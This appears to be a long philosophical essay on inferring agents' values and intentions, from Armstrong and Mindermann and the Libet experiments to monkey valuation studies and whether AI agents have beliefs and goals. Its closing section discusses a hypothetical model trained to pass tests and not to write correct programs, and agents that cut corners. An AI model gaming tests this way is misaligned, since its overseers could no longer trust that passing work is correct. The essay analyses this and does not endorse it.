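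The first answer is correct, and it means that having beliefs is more than being predictable as a believer. But Dennett can keep most of his view, because behaviour can still be excellent evidence of a mind. In *True Believers* he points out that making a system's behaviour even ten per cent more varied tends to make its insides many times more complicated. The brain is small and quick, so it must rely on compact general principles. So in the actual world, someone who talks sensibly for an hour on any subject is not reading answers from a stored list. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) likewise tries to reconcile the philosophers' view that the test is hopelessly flawed with the sense that only orneriness could make us deny intelligence to a machine that really passed it.

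### Same choices, opposite values

Even if we know that the man on the ladder is an agent, we might be unable to tell from his behaviour what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) because engineers want machines to learn people's preferences by watching them.

They call a complete account of what someone would do in each situation a *policy*. Two things together explain it. A *reward function* gives each option a number for how good the person considers it, and a *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. Observers see the policy and have to work back to the pair. Many pairs yield the same policy, and here are three for the man's choice:

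| Planner | Reward for climbing | Reward for staying down | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 3 | 1 | Climbs |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −3 | −1 | Climbs |
| Climbs whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Climbs |

In the first row he is rational and wants his hat. In the second he is perfectly *anti-rational*, meaning that he always does what he likes least, and he would much rather stay down. In the third he values nothing. Watching him for longer does not show which row is correct, because changing the sign of every reward and reversing the planner gives the same choice in every situation. Asking him does not help either, because saying "I want my hat" is also behaviour, and the anti-rational man says it because it is what he least wants to say.

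Allowing for mistakes does not solve the problem. Economists and engineers often assume that people choose better options more often, but not always, with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the reward and β measures how reliably the person follows it. With β = 1 and rewards of 3 and 1, the man climbs 88% of the time, since e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. The figure is the same with β = −1 and rewards of −3 and −1. It is also the same with β = ½ and rewards of 6 and 2, so we cannot tell from his choices whether he wants the hat a little and chooses carefully or wants it a lot and chooses carelessly.

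In general, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always some planner that turns the reward function into the policy. The planner in the third row does this by producing the same policy whatever the rewards are.

The anti-rational man may be only a trick of notation. If a number guides his choices just as a cost would, perhaps we should call it a cost, and then the first two rows describe the same man, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperature. That is plausible for a perfect reversal of signs, but other pairs of descriptions differ in ways that matter in practice. For example, somebody who misses his train every Monday may dislike his job, or he may always underestimate how long the walk takes, and a friend who wanted to help would give him different advice in each case.

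### Why simplicity does not decide

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and the anti-rational man looks like a needlessly complicated theory. Armstrong and Mindermann show that he isn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the true pair, whatever it is, and suppose that its shortest program has length L.
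2. Running the true planner on the true rewards gives the person's policy.
3. Add a few instructions: give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and always take the highest reward.
4. The result is a second pair with the same policy, on which the person never makes a mistake. Its program is longer than L by at most a small fixed amount, which is the same for everybody.
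5. Changing the signs in this pair, or replacing it with a planner that ignores rewards, also takes only a few instructions.

The true pair can therefore never be much simpler than these false ones, and it may well be more complicated because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. The policy alone does not contain that information. For the man who misses trains, a program in which he wants to miss the train is shorter than one that includes his wish to arrive and his faulty sense of distance.

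So an observer needs assumptions that do not come from behaviour. If she assumes that β is positive, she rules out the anti-rational man, but if she also treats all errors as random, she will take every systematic mistake for a preference. She could use Dennett's rule and start from the desires that people ought to have. She could also treat certain reactions as evidence of error. If the man runs for the train and swears when it leaves, most people would conclude that he wanted to catch it, but that assumes running and swearing express frustration. Such assumptions are reasonable, and so widely shared that people rarely notice making them, but a machine has to acquire them. Information about a system's internal structure might also help, if one part handled rewards and another handled planning.

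Mises in effect made such an assumption when he called all action rational. But even he has to decide whether the peasant who lights a candle wants a good harvest and falsely believes the candle will help, or simply wants to light a candle, and the act is consistent with both.

The result also creates a difficulty for Dennett, who said that what someone believes and wants is whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to them. Brown and Jones disagreed about what Ella would do, but the rational and anti-rational interpretations of the man on the ladder predict the same behaviour for the rest of his life, so predictive success cannot favour either. Dennett can exclude the anti-rational interpretation because his method starts by assuming rationality, not because that interpretation predicts less well.

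### Testing for an agent

Some researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough to test for it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes, roughly, that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. It uses this definition to derive a method for finding agents in experimental data.

Suppose a box has three levers, A, B and C, and A releases cheese. A hungry mouse presses A. If an experimenter rewires the box so that B releases the cheese, the mouse will soon press B. A stone that had fallen on lever A would have released the cheese just as well before the rewiring, but it will stay on A afterwards. The criterion explains this difference without assuming anything about mouse brains.

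It gives a less definite answer about the thermostat, because the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If a thermostat were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it would still close the circuit in a cold room and make the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But the electrician would have wired it differently if she had known that it controlled a cooler, so the system does adapt if we count her as part of it.

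It also depends on what we call a policy. We can say that the mouse changed its policy from pressing A to pressing B, or that it followed one policy throughout, which was to try the levers and stick with any that gave cheese. A robot version of Block's machine, with a listed response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds, would switch levers as quickly as the mouse. Its behaviour alone would not show whether it was adapting or looking up listed responses.

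Kenton's criterion sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how far a system's behaviour is directed at a given goal, based on how well one can predict the behaviour from the goal alone. For each level of success the system could have, they predict its behaviour using the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. In simple cases this is equivalent to adjusting β in the formula above. The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, which we can measure in bits gained over random guessing.

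For the mouse, let the goal be cheese, worth 1 for lever A and 0 for the others:

| What the mouse presses | Best prediction from the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always A | 1.58 |
| A 80% of the time, B and C 10% each | The same percentages | 0.66 |
| Each lever a third of the time | The same percentages | 0 |
| Always B | Never A, and B and C half the time each | 0.58 |

In the first row, the prediction gives probability 1 to what the mouse does and a random guess gives it one third, so the gain is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

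The mouse in the last row never gets any cheese, yet it scores nearly as high as one that usually does, because always avoiding the cheese is also a regular relation to it. The measure gives the same scores whether the goal is to get cheese or avoid it, so the problem of opposite values returns. The sign of β can distinguish the two goals, but only if we have already decided that the mouse is not anti-rational.

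To use the measure, someone also has to propose the goal. If any goal is allowed, "pressing B" counts as one, and the mouse in the last row gets the full 1.58. Every perfectly predictable system would then count as fully directed at doing whatever it does, which is the false pair that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. The stone on lever A also gets a full score for cheese, because the measure is based only on what happens with the levers as they are. Kenton's test would exclude the stone, so the two methods work better together.

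More recent work has applied these questions to AI. *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (2025) examines how fully such models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. Supplying the goal avoids the problem of finding it, but does not show whether a model has any goal that nobody gave it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) challenges the idea that goal-directedness is a measurable property that exists independently of an observer.

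Dennett used the phrase in that title for the conclusion he wanted to avoid about the Martians. He answered that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then works is an objective fact. Similarly, an observer of the mouse chooses the goal, the boundary of the system and the range of situations, but after that the score doesn't depend on her. However, no score can show that the goal she chose is the one the mouse really has.

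## What brain experiments show about intention and valuation

We can't tell from behaviour alone what the man on the ladder values, but we might be able to tell from his brain. Neuroscientists have so far studied smaller matters than wanting a hat, such as when a person flicks her wrist, which of two buttons she presses, and how much apple juice a monkey will give up for grape juice. They have recorded brain activity that precedes such choices and changed some of them by passing a current through the brain.

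### Libet's clock

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked five people to watch a dot move round a clock face and to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of negative voltage that Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered in 1965. It is too faint to detect before a single movement, so Libet averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements.

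People reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement, and the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the urge. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to perform it. As *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* points out, he did not reject free will, because he thought a person who had become aware of the urge could veto the movement.

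The order of events does not show that the urge had no effect. If a woman writes a letter on Monday and posts it on Tuesday, it arrives because she posted it, even though the writing came first. To rule out an effect, Libet would have had to show that people would have moved in the same way without the urge, which he did not test. Anyone who accepts causal closure already expects an urge to have physical causes, which would usually come before it.

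It is also doubtful that the urge was the intention. *The performance of mind* objects that Libet's subjects had consciously decided to move a finger before the potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Similarly, the man on the ladder decided to get his hat before he fetched the ladder. He would probably struggle to say when he decided to lift his left foot, but nobody would infer that he climbed unintentionally.

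Critics have also doubted the clock readings. Libet found that people could time a touch on the skin to within about 50 milliseconds, far less than the gap he reported, but an urge may not begin as sharply as a touch. Some possible sources of error look unimportant. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) moderately altered the bodily feedback people received and found no effect.

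The veto does not help much, because decisions to hold back also have precursors in the brain. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose between pressing a key at once and briefly delaying. In 13 participants, brain activity before the signal to respond predicted which they would do. Any argument from earlier brain activity against decisions to move therefore applies equally to decisions to hold back.

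### Predicting which button

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried to predict both what people would choose and when. Fourteen people lay in a scanner that measures changes in the brain's blood supply and pressed a left or a right button whenever they felt the urge. A letter on a screen changed every half second, and each person reported which letter was showing when they decided. A program trained on the same person's other presses could predict the button from activity at the very front of the brain up to seven seconds before the reported decision. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* adds that activity in the supplementary motor area, a region that helps prepare movements, determined the timing of the decision.

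The program was right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Knowing for certain which of two buttons a person will press amounts to one bit of information, and a prediction with 60% accuracy supplies about 0.03 bits. A slight bias toward the left button, perhaps because the person had just pressed the right one, could produce a result like this without any decision. Andersen's group did much better at predicting which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for, but they recorded from neurons that encode plans the animal has already formed. Soon's result is good evidence that earlier brain states influence an arbitrary choice, but weak evidence that the brain had already made the choice.

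### Noise that reaches a threshold

Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the moment when the brain unconsciously decided to move. Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explained the potential differently. Activity in the motor system constantly drifts up and down. When people have agreed to move soon but have no reason to choose one moment over another, they keep this activity fairly close to the level that triggers a movement, and a chance fluctuation then raises it to that level.

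In each small step of time, Δt, the activity x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

- I is a constant push, which represents the mild pressure to get on with the task.
- k is the leak, which pulls x back down more strongly the higher it is.
- ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step, and c sets the size of the noise.

The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would settle at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance, and the person would never move. Noise typically moves x about 0.1 to either side of that level, so x eventually crosses the threshold. The leak takes about 1.4 seconds to halve a fluctuation, so x is usually high for a while before it crosses.

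This explains how a steady build-up can appear in the average even when nothing prepared the movement. Suppose a river rises and falls with the rain and floods a road when it is two metres deep. Its average depth over the days before each flood will show a smooth rise, since the river must have been nearly two metres deep the day before. But the river has also risen nearly as far on many other occasions and gone down again. The average leaves these out because it covers only the days before floods, just as Libet's covered only the seconds before movements.

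Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They chose the model's parameters to fit how long people waited before moving, and the same parameters closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential (r² = 0.96) in the 14 people who showed one. Next they interrupted people at random times with a click, which was their signal to press the button at once. If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative on trials with fast responses than on trials with slow ones, even though people couldn't predict the click.

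On this account, the brain's decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. Participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press, so most of Libet's gap disappears. The researchers said they had shown only that the potential could come from spontaneous activity, not that it does.

Later work suggests that noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared people skipping a tedious wait when they chose with people skipping it on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial before the freely chosen skips, and the model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased beforehand, which looks like some kind of preparation. More recently, *Probing for intentions* concluded that the early part of the potential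 does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, and described its role in starting movements as still contested.

### Choices that matter to the chooser

Whether someone flexes a wrist now or two seconds later makes no difference. To study a choice that matters, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, gave 18 people pairs of charities to choose between. In some blocks of trials, the key they pressed decided which charity would get $1,000, while in others each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The screen and keys were the same in both kinds of block.

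People took 2.33 seconds on average over the choices that mattered and 0.99 seconds over the arbitrary ones. Their choices matched their own earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time, close to chance, when it was arbitrary. The researchers found a readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered.

The evidence that the readiness potential is absent before deliberate choices is weaker than the evidence that it is present before arbitrary ones. The first analysis of the deliberate choices was inconclusive. A second, which compared the voltage with its level just before the final half second, gave moderate support for there being no potential. However, five of the 18 people had a significant downward slope in voltage before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The slower speed of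 deliberate choices does not seem to explain the result, since it remained when Maoz and colleagues compared the faster half of the people in the deliberate trials with the slower half in the arbitrary ones.

The result fits Schurger's model, because a strong preference for one charity can bring the decision to its threshold with little contribution from noise. The result also makes it risky to apply Libet's conclusion to decisions that people make for reasons. But it does not show that conscious thought comes first in those decisions. Weighing two charities presumably also happens in the brain and begins before the key press, even if it produces no readiness potential at the top of the scalp.

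### Urges from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of awake patients to find out which areas they must avoid cutting. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes what happened when Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area. With a low current, patients reported an urge to move a particular part of the body. A stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract.

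In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients with brain tumours. When surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. With more current, the patients believed they had done so, although their muscles had shown no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients' mouths and limbs moved, but the patients firmly denied having moved. The sample is small, and *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one tumour lay close to the stimulated site and may have caused the brain to reorganise.

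Other surgeons asked patients to keep up a voluntary hand movement and say how it was going. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* reports that stimulating either the premotor cortex or the area that receives touch from the body stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that the hand had stopped. Like Anscombe's man at the pump when the pipe has burst, these patients knew what they were trying to do but were wrong about whether they were doing it.

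These experiments go beyond the scalp recordings because the surgeon causes the urge instead of waiting for it. They support a causal connection from brain activity to a conscious desire to move, the direction Mises said nobody understood. But the desires were very simple. Asked why he wanted to move his arm, a patient could presumably have said only that he felt like it. The man on the ladder wants to lift his arm to reach his hat, and he would lose interest in lifting it if the hat blew down. Nothing in these reports suggests that an electrode produced a desire connected in this way to a person's other aims and beliefs.

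### What a monkey will give up

To find valuation in the brain, experimenters first need to know what the animal values and how much. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain that because value is subjective, measuring it requires a choice in which the animal gives up some of one thing to get another. In an example from Harvard (2007), a monkey that chooses three units of apple juice as often as one unit of grape juice values grape juice three times as much per unit.

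In practice, experimenters offer many combinations and fit a curve to the choices. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, used a formula of this kind, where A is the preferred juice, the q's are the quantities on offer and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability:

probability of choosing B = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A))

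The monkey is indifferent when the probability is one half, which happens when the expression in brackets is zero. The ratio q_B/q_A is then exp(−a₀/a₁), which is the relative value of the two juices. The number a₁ measures how sharply the monkey distinguishes better offers from worse ones, much as β did for the man on the ladder.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys made such choices. In one session the curve put the preferred juice at 4.1 times the value of the other. They found neurons of three kinds, whose firing varied with the value of one of the juices on offer, with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, or with which juice that was. Here is what each kind would follow in a monkey that values grape juice at three times as much as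 apple, with values in units of apple juice:

| Offer | Choice | Value of the grape offer | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 3 | 3 |
| 1 grape or 4 apple | Apple | 3 | 4 |
| 2 grape or 5 apple | Grape | 6 | 6 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 3 | 6 |

A neuron that follows the value of the chosen juice fires at the same rate in the last two rows. The monkey drinks two units of grape juice in one case and six of apple in the other, so the taste and the amount both differ. But the two drinks are worth the same to this monkey, which values grape juice three times as much as apple. They would not be worth the same to a monkey that valued it only twice as much. The firing is a physical event, but the experimenters could not have recognised the pattern without treating the monkey as an animal that prefers some drinks to others.

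Other findings make it less likely that these neurons respond to something simpler than value. Grattan and Glimcher (2014), in *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, had two monkeys look towards 81 locations to get juice, and the neurons' responses did not depend on which eye movement earned it. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys drink until their choices showed that one reward had lost more value than another. The neurons' responses changed along with the choices, although the rewards stayed the same.

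Brain activity can supply some of the information that behaviour leaves out. A monkey may choose the second of two offers because it values that juice more, or because it is biased towards whatever comes second. The choice looks the same either way, just as the man misses his train whether he dislikes his job or misjudged the walk. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa compared offers that monkeys saw together with offers they saw one after the other. They found that the bias towards one position in the sequence arose while the monkey was comparing values, not in the signals for the values themselves. They could therefore call the bias a mistake that left the monkey with less juice.

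This is progress on the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, but it still requires assumptions. The experimenters identified the value signals by assuming that monkeys mostly choose what they value. An anti-rational monkey with the opposite preferences, which always took the drink it liked less, would make the same choices, and the same neurons would fire. Researchers couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary monkey by whether firing goes up or down, because some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value increases and others fire less.

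### Changing a choice with a current

Until 2020 most of this evidence was correlational. In Washington University in St. Louis' *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, the senior researcher on the stimulation experiments, says that value signals might guide learning, emotion or attention instead of choice. To test whether they affect choice, he and his colleagues altered the signals in three monkeys.

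In one experiment, two monkeys chose between two offers shown one after the other. Applying an electric current of at least 100 microamps to the brain during one offer made them more likely to choose the other, whether the current came during the first offer (29 sessions) or the second (25 sessions). A strong current seems to disrupt the valuation taking place at the time. Current during the second offer also made choices more erratic, presumably because the monkey compares the two offers then.

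Raising the value of just one juice was harder, because the neurons for the two juices lie mixed together and an electrode excites both kinds. Ballesta and colleagues solved this problem by using the way these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose each group's firing rises by 20 spikes a second from the worst offer to the best. If the grape offers cover a range of 10 units of value and the apple offers cover only 4, one extra spike a second represents half a unit for grape and a fifth of a unit for apple. A weak current that adds two spikes a second to both groups therefore adds a whole unit to the value of the grape juice and only 0.4 to that of the apple, so the monkey should shift towards grape.

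The researchers tested this in two monkeys over 97 sessions, with a current of 50 microamps. The choices shifted towards the juice with the larger range, as they had predicted. The correlation was moderate, at least 0.34 on both measures, but it appeared in each monkey.

A critic such as Baumgartner can still say that the current changed the brain and the brain alone changed the choice. But the researchers worked out which way the choice would shift by treating extra firing as extra value. The same current in the same place could favour either juice, depending on which had the wider range of values. Someone who described only the current and the tissue near the electrode would have had no reason to expect this.

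The role of the orbitofrontal cortex is less certain in other animals. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, shut down the middle part of the region in rats and found no effect on their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, severely disrupted the choices of mice by inactivating the outer part, and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex for their economic decisions. Differences in the species, the tasks or the exact areas might explain the disagreement.

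In humans, some of the evidence comes from brain injuries. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex chose between foods. The patients were more likely than other people to prefer one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No set of values for the three foods would explain such choices, so the damage seems to have impaired valuation or comparison in general rather than the taste for any one food. Padoa-Schioppa told Washington University in St. Louis that the same circuit probably also helps people to choose a career or a spouse. That claim goes far beyond choices between juices, and the stimulation experiments do not test it.

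### From firing to content

Because these neurons adjust to the offers, an observer can't read a value from the firing rate alone. The same rate may stand for a small value in a session with small offers and a large value in a session with large ones. The observer would also need to know what the monkey had recently been offered and which juice the neuron's firing related to. The experimenters learned the second of these by giving the monkey juice and watching what it chose. Soon's program also had to learn from presses that its experimenters had already labelled as left or right.

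A fuller physical record might make up for some of this. If the observer could follow the juice from the tube to the monkey's mouth and work out what the monkey would do with other offers, she could probably discover that certain neurons fire in proportion to a quantity that predicts its choices. To call this quantity value, she would have to assume that the monkey generally chooses what it wants. The physical facts might still determine what the monkey values, as with offers in a market.

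The experiments show more of a connection than Mises thought anyone could yet see, but they don't derive intentions or valuations from physical causes. Some brain activity correlates with intentions and valuations, some can be used to predict them better than chance, and a current in the right part of the brain can produce an urge to move or change which drink a monkey takes. Researchers might one day use a brain scanner to tell that a man is climbing to get his hat. But they would have to train it on other people's brains, after finding out what each of those people was trying to do.

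## Whether AI systems have beliefs and purposes of their own

Someone scanning a person's brain can assume that the person is trying to do something, but people who study AI systems can't assume the same of those systems. Most of the dispute is about large language models, which are neural networks that learn from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and about the AI agents that companies build from them. These agents run a language model repeatedly and use its output to operate tools, so they can edit files, search the web or send email.

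### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes to judge AI systems by the same conditions as people. He thinks that a system has free will if it meets three of them:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

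He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. He does not refer to feelings in either definition.

List tests whether a system is an agent by asking whether we explain it best by treating it as one. He adapts this test from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett holds that any system we can predict well in this way is an agent by definition, whereas List treats our success only as evidence, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. This helps with Block's machine, which has no mind even though its conversation is excellent evidence of one. But it also means that a good explanation can't settle whether a system is an agent, because the system must really have states that function as beliefs and goals.

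Critics say AI systems are just mechanisms. List replies that the same objection would apply to humans, since a person consists of cells that have no minds. We can describe a voter as a biophysical system, and it may still be true that she chose a party because she preferred it. The reply seems right, and it resembles Goldman's reply to Malcolm. It removes a reason for denying that AI systems have purposes, but gives no reason to think they do.

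The second condition, having more than one possible action, looks hard for a computer to meet if its exact state fixes what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The same beliefs and goals are compatible with many exact states, which may lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at the level of beliefs and goals.

However, any coarse description leaves more than one outcome open. If we say only that somebody has put a coin into a chocolate machine, our description leaves open whether it will deliver a bar, but the machine has no choice. List would say that we don't need to appeal to choices to explain the machine. That is fair, but then the second condition adds little to the first, because any system we have good reason to treat as an agent will meet it.

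List wants to avoid attributing free will too widely. He thinks that saying a chess computer chooses over-interprets it, because we can describe it equally well as following a rule that leads from each position to the next. I doubt that he can exclude chess computers on this ground, since, as Dennett pointed out, an opponent can't make practical use of such a rule. A language model also follows a rule of this kind, in which billions of numbers determine how likely each next word is. If the practical difficulty of using the rule matters, some chess computers may also count as choosing, and if it doesn't, language models may not.

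Agents built from language models strengthen List's case in one respect, because many of them write down their findings and plans in English, and these notes affect what they do next. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that such agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts of what these are, though a theorist who ties belief to the inner organisation of human minds may disagree. The case for a plain chatbot is weaker. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds that language models meet the usual conditions for representing things, but treats whether they have stable dispositions to act as a further question.

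### Borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against the view that AI systems have beliefs of their own in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the characters it lists, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. In his view, the characters mean something only to the people outside, and whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is likewise in the minds of the people who program and use it.

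List's reply about mechanisms does not answer this, because Searle thought that brains are machines too. He believed that brains produce understanding through particular physical powers, which he never specified, and that a program does not have these powers merely by being a program.

A better reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. But Searle's own objection to Leibniz's mill counts against this answer, because the man's failure to find understanding among the rules is weak evidence that the whole process contains none.

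A newer version of the argument concerns what a system has contact with. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes Bender and Koller's example of a clever octopus that intercepts messages between two stranded people. The octopus learns to predict the messages and then impersonates one of the writers, but it fails when a good answer depends on things it could never observe.

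The worry that an AI system's words only borrow their meaning from people is fair when the system has only ever received text. It applies less to an agent's words for files, since the agent can delete a file and then check the folder to see that it is gone. Borrowing also doesn't easily explain how a model can invent a name for something new. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), this is easier to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions. A follower of Searle can still say that the name refers to nothing until somebody reads it.

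Freire and colleagues argue that describing a system with words such as "wants" and "believes" is no evidence that it has intentionality. People who watch a short film of moving triangles and circles describe a chase, a fight and an escape. Users also credited ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, with understanding. Some philosophers answer that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a modern chatbot. However, better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

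This is a good reason to distrust impressions. List, however, relies on how well a description explains what a system does, not on how readily people use it. Calling a triangle angry is easy and predicts very little. Saying that an agent wants a certain result may predict what it will do in an untried situation, and a successful prediction is some evidence, though not proof.

### Model, character or running agent

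Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest that a chatbot is always playing a part. If the text it receives begins by describing a helpful assistant, the likeliest continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. They compare this with a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot may only produce answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the program generate its reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. (They point out that it could commit itself by writing the object down in hidden notes.)

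On this view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the model that produces it has none. An actor who plays a poisoner has aims of his own, such as earning a living, and we call the poisoning a pretence because he doesn't share his character's aim. But if a model has no aims of its own, it is hard to see what makes its performance a pretence. And an actor who pumped real poison into a house would harm the people inside whatever part he was playing. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that once a system can affect the world, for example by sending email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one looks "a little moot".

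They were discussing models before the further training that turns them into products, and that training might fix a character more firmly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this for beliefs. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and trained a simple classifier to identify true statements from a model's internal activity. They then scored falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as that an invisible aether transmits light. A score of 0 was typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

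Instructing a model to be the character changed its answers but hardly changed how it represented these falsehoods. In the larger of two models, training on 300 answers in character raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. Deeper training, which included teaching the model to describe itself as the character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time.

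The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text. If it does track something like belief, the result from instructions alone supports comparing the model to an actor, who can say things he doesn't believe. But it also suggests that the model has something like beliefs of its own, apart from the role it plays, which Shanahan and colleagues denied. The experiment did not test whether the model has anything like goals of its own.

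It is also unclear what would have the goals. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists four things the philosopher David Chalmers considers we might be talking to: the model, the hardware, a virtual instance of the model, and the thread of a conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses the thread. He calls its states "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires.

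Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting character a chatbot user seems to talk to is an illusion, because different data centres may produce successive replies and only a written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer that the character was never inside a machine. They think it may be a real pattern in the conversation, in Dennett's sense, because we need its beliefs and desires to predict how the conversation will go. They accept that two friends who play a queen and a bard in *Dungeons & Dragons* do not create two extra minds, since the players' own minds explain the game more simply. A critic can say the same about a chatbot if the model's tendencies explain the conversation more simply than the character does.

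I think the best candidate for having beliefs and purposes is the running agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, its tools and the record of what it has done so far. A stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, and a character in a text cannot delete a file, but a running agent can. List similarly says that free will would belong to the whole AI system rather than the computer, as it belongs to a person rather than their brain. The model still matters for predicting what agents will do. If many agents run on the same model and all of them cut corners under different instructions, the tendency presumably comes from the model.

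### Whose aims training produces

If selection gave the heart its function, training may give functions to a model. In training by reward, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. A habit strengthened this way exists because of what it led to, as Wright required of a function. The jay learned to avoid monarchs in a similar way.

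In selection theories, a system's function does not depend on what anybody intended. On these theories, the fact that designers choose how to score a model's attempts does not show that the only aims involved are theirs, as with a thermostat. Suppose the designers want correct programs but reward programs that pass tests. If some incorrect programs passed during training, the rewards strengthened whatever habits had produced them, and the model has a function its designers never wanted. If only correct programs ever passed, we cannot tell from the model's history whether it aims at correct programs or at passing tests. Fodor raised the same problem about the frog.

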